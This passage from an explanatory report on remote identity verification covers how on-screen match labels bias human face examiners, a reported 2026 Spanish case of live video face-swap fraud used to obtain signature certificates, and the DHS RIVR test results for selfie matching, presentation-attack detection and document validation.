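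Either method works best if the examiner judges independently. In all three experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared faces that already carried an on-screen label such as "same" or "different", and they made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how such labels influence people. Volunteers saw an earlier decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person, before rating how similar two faces were. The label shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of its supposed source. They were no worse at telling same-person from different-person pairs, so they were still paying attention to the faces. The label changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match.

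A small shift like this can undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose that an examiner working alone accepts 10 percent of impostors, and that seeing "match" on the screen lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation. She would then accept about 22 percent. If the matcher also accepts 10 percent, the share of impostors who beat both rises from 1 percent to 2.2 percent. An office can reduce this risk by having examiners record their judgement before they see the matcher's result.

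A morph detector's alarm could influence an examiner in a similar way, though neither experiment tested this. If only one alarm in 140 is correct, an examiner who trusts the detector may reject many honest applicants. After seeing hundreds of false alarms, an examiner may also start to dismiss the detector's alarms.

### Face swaps in a video call

A face swap injected into a live video can fool a matcher and an examiner at the same time, because it replaces the attacker's face with the expected one. In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of using such a swap to obtain electronic signature certificates in other people's names. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that, according to police, he appeared in video calls with forged identity cards while software changed his face in real time to match each card's photograph.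 Police say he made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people.

He also prepared for checks of the card itself. Genuine cards have holograms that change under light, so he placed coloured household bulbs around the room and tilted the forgeries in front of the webcam to imitate the effect. During one call, the software lagged and the swapped face disappeared for about a second, exposing his own face to the company's security staff.

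The police have not said how many attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). Europa Press reports that he managed to impersonate multiple victims, which suggests that some attempts succeeded. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* describes the case as a camera injection, but the police account in the other two reports doesn't explain how the altered video entered the call.

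A second matcher would probably have added almost nothing here. The face on the screen and the photograph on the card were false in the same way, so they matched, and every good matcher should have accepted the pair. So should an examiner who only compared faces. A comparison with the photograph in the government's records could have helped if the photographs on the cards didn't look like the real holders.

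The investigation began after the company reported a series of suspicious requests, according to Help Net Security. Police followed his communications and payments and linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on how convincing a face is, so it can expose a fraudster even when the face swap works perfectly.

### The US government's tests of remote identity checks

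The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the separate parts of a remote identity check in a programme called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports these results from the first round:

| Check | Genuine users or documents accepted (median) | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfie compared with document photograph | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
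| Detection of masks, screens and similar objects | 96% | 53% of the most successful kind (median) |
| Document validation | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents (median) |

DHS reported that about one legitimate user in four failed to complete the whole process. Independent errors would produce the same figure, since multiplying the three median acceptance rates gives 75 percent. The share of honest users who fail rises quickly when a service adds checks, even if two of the three rarely reject anyone wrongly.

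The impressive figure for selfie matching is a poor guide to how well a service stops face swaps. The matcher can catch an impostor who shows his own face beside somebody else's card, but it will normally accept a swapped face that matches the card. The two other checks then have to stop the attack. If they miss it at the median rates of 47 and 13 percent, and their errors are independent, about 6 percent of attempts succeed. If injected video bypasses the detector for masks and screens entirely, the rate rises to 13 percent, and 38 independent attempts would produce about five successes on average. The Spanish company used other checks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a service also needs to notice repeated attempts.

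Some products performed very differently from the medians. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 systems for detecting masks and similar objects missed none of the attacks. In document validation, one product rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of fraudulent ones. This is worse than rejecting documents at random, because the product accepted a larger share of fraudulent documents than of genuine ones.

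In September 2026, DHS announced a second round, with a separate experimental test for face deepfakes. Vendors of document checks can also choose to have their products tested on digitally generated or altered documents. The test counts a crash on a fraudulent document as a detection, so a high detection rate could include documents that the software failed to process.

Methods for detecting injected video are less mature than face matching. Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometric Laboratories described both the technology and the standards for testing it as still maturing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. DHS sought tools to protect live video from injection in 2024. Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security seeks tools to verify AI-generated digital twins* reports that it now also plans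 to fund checks in operating systems, device drivers, browsers and hardware. A check on whether the video comes from the phone's camera doesn't involve judging the face, so its errors should have little to do with those of a matcher or an examiner.
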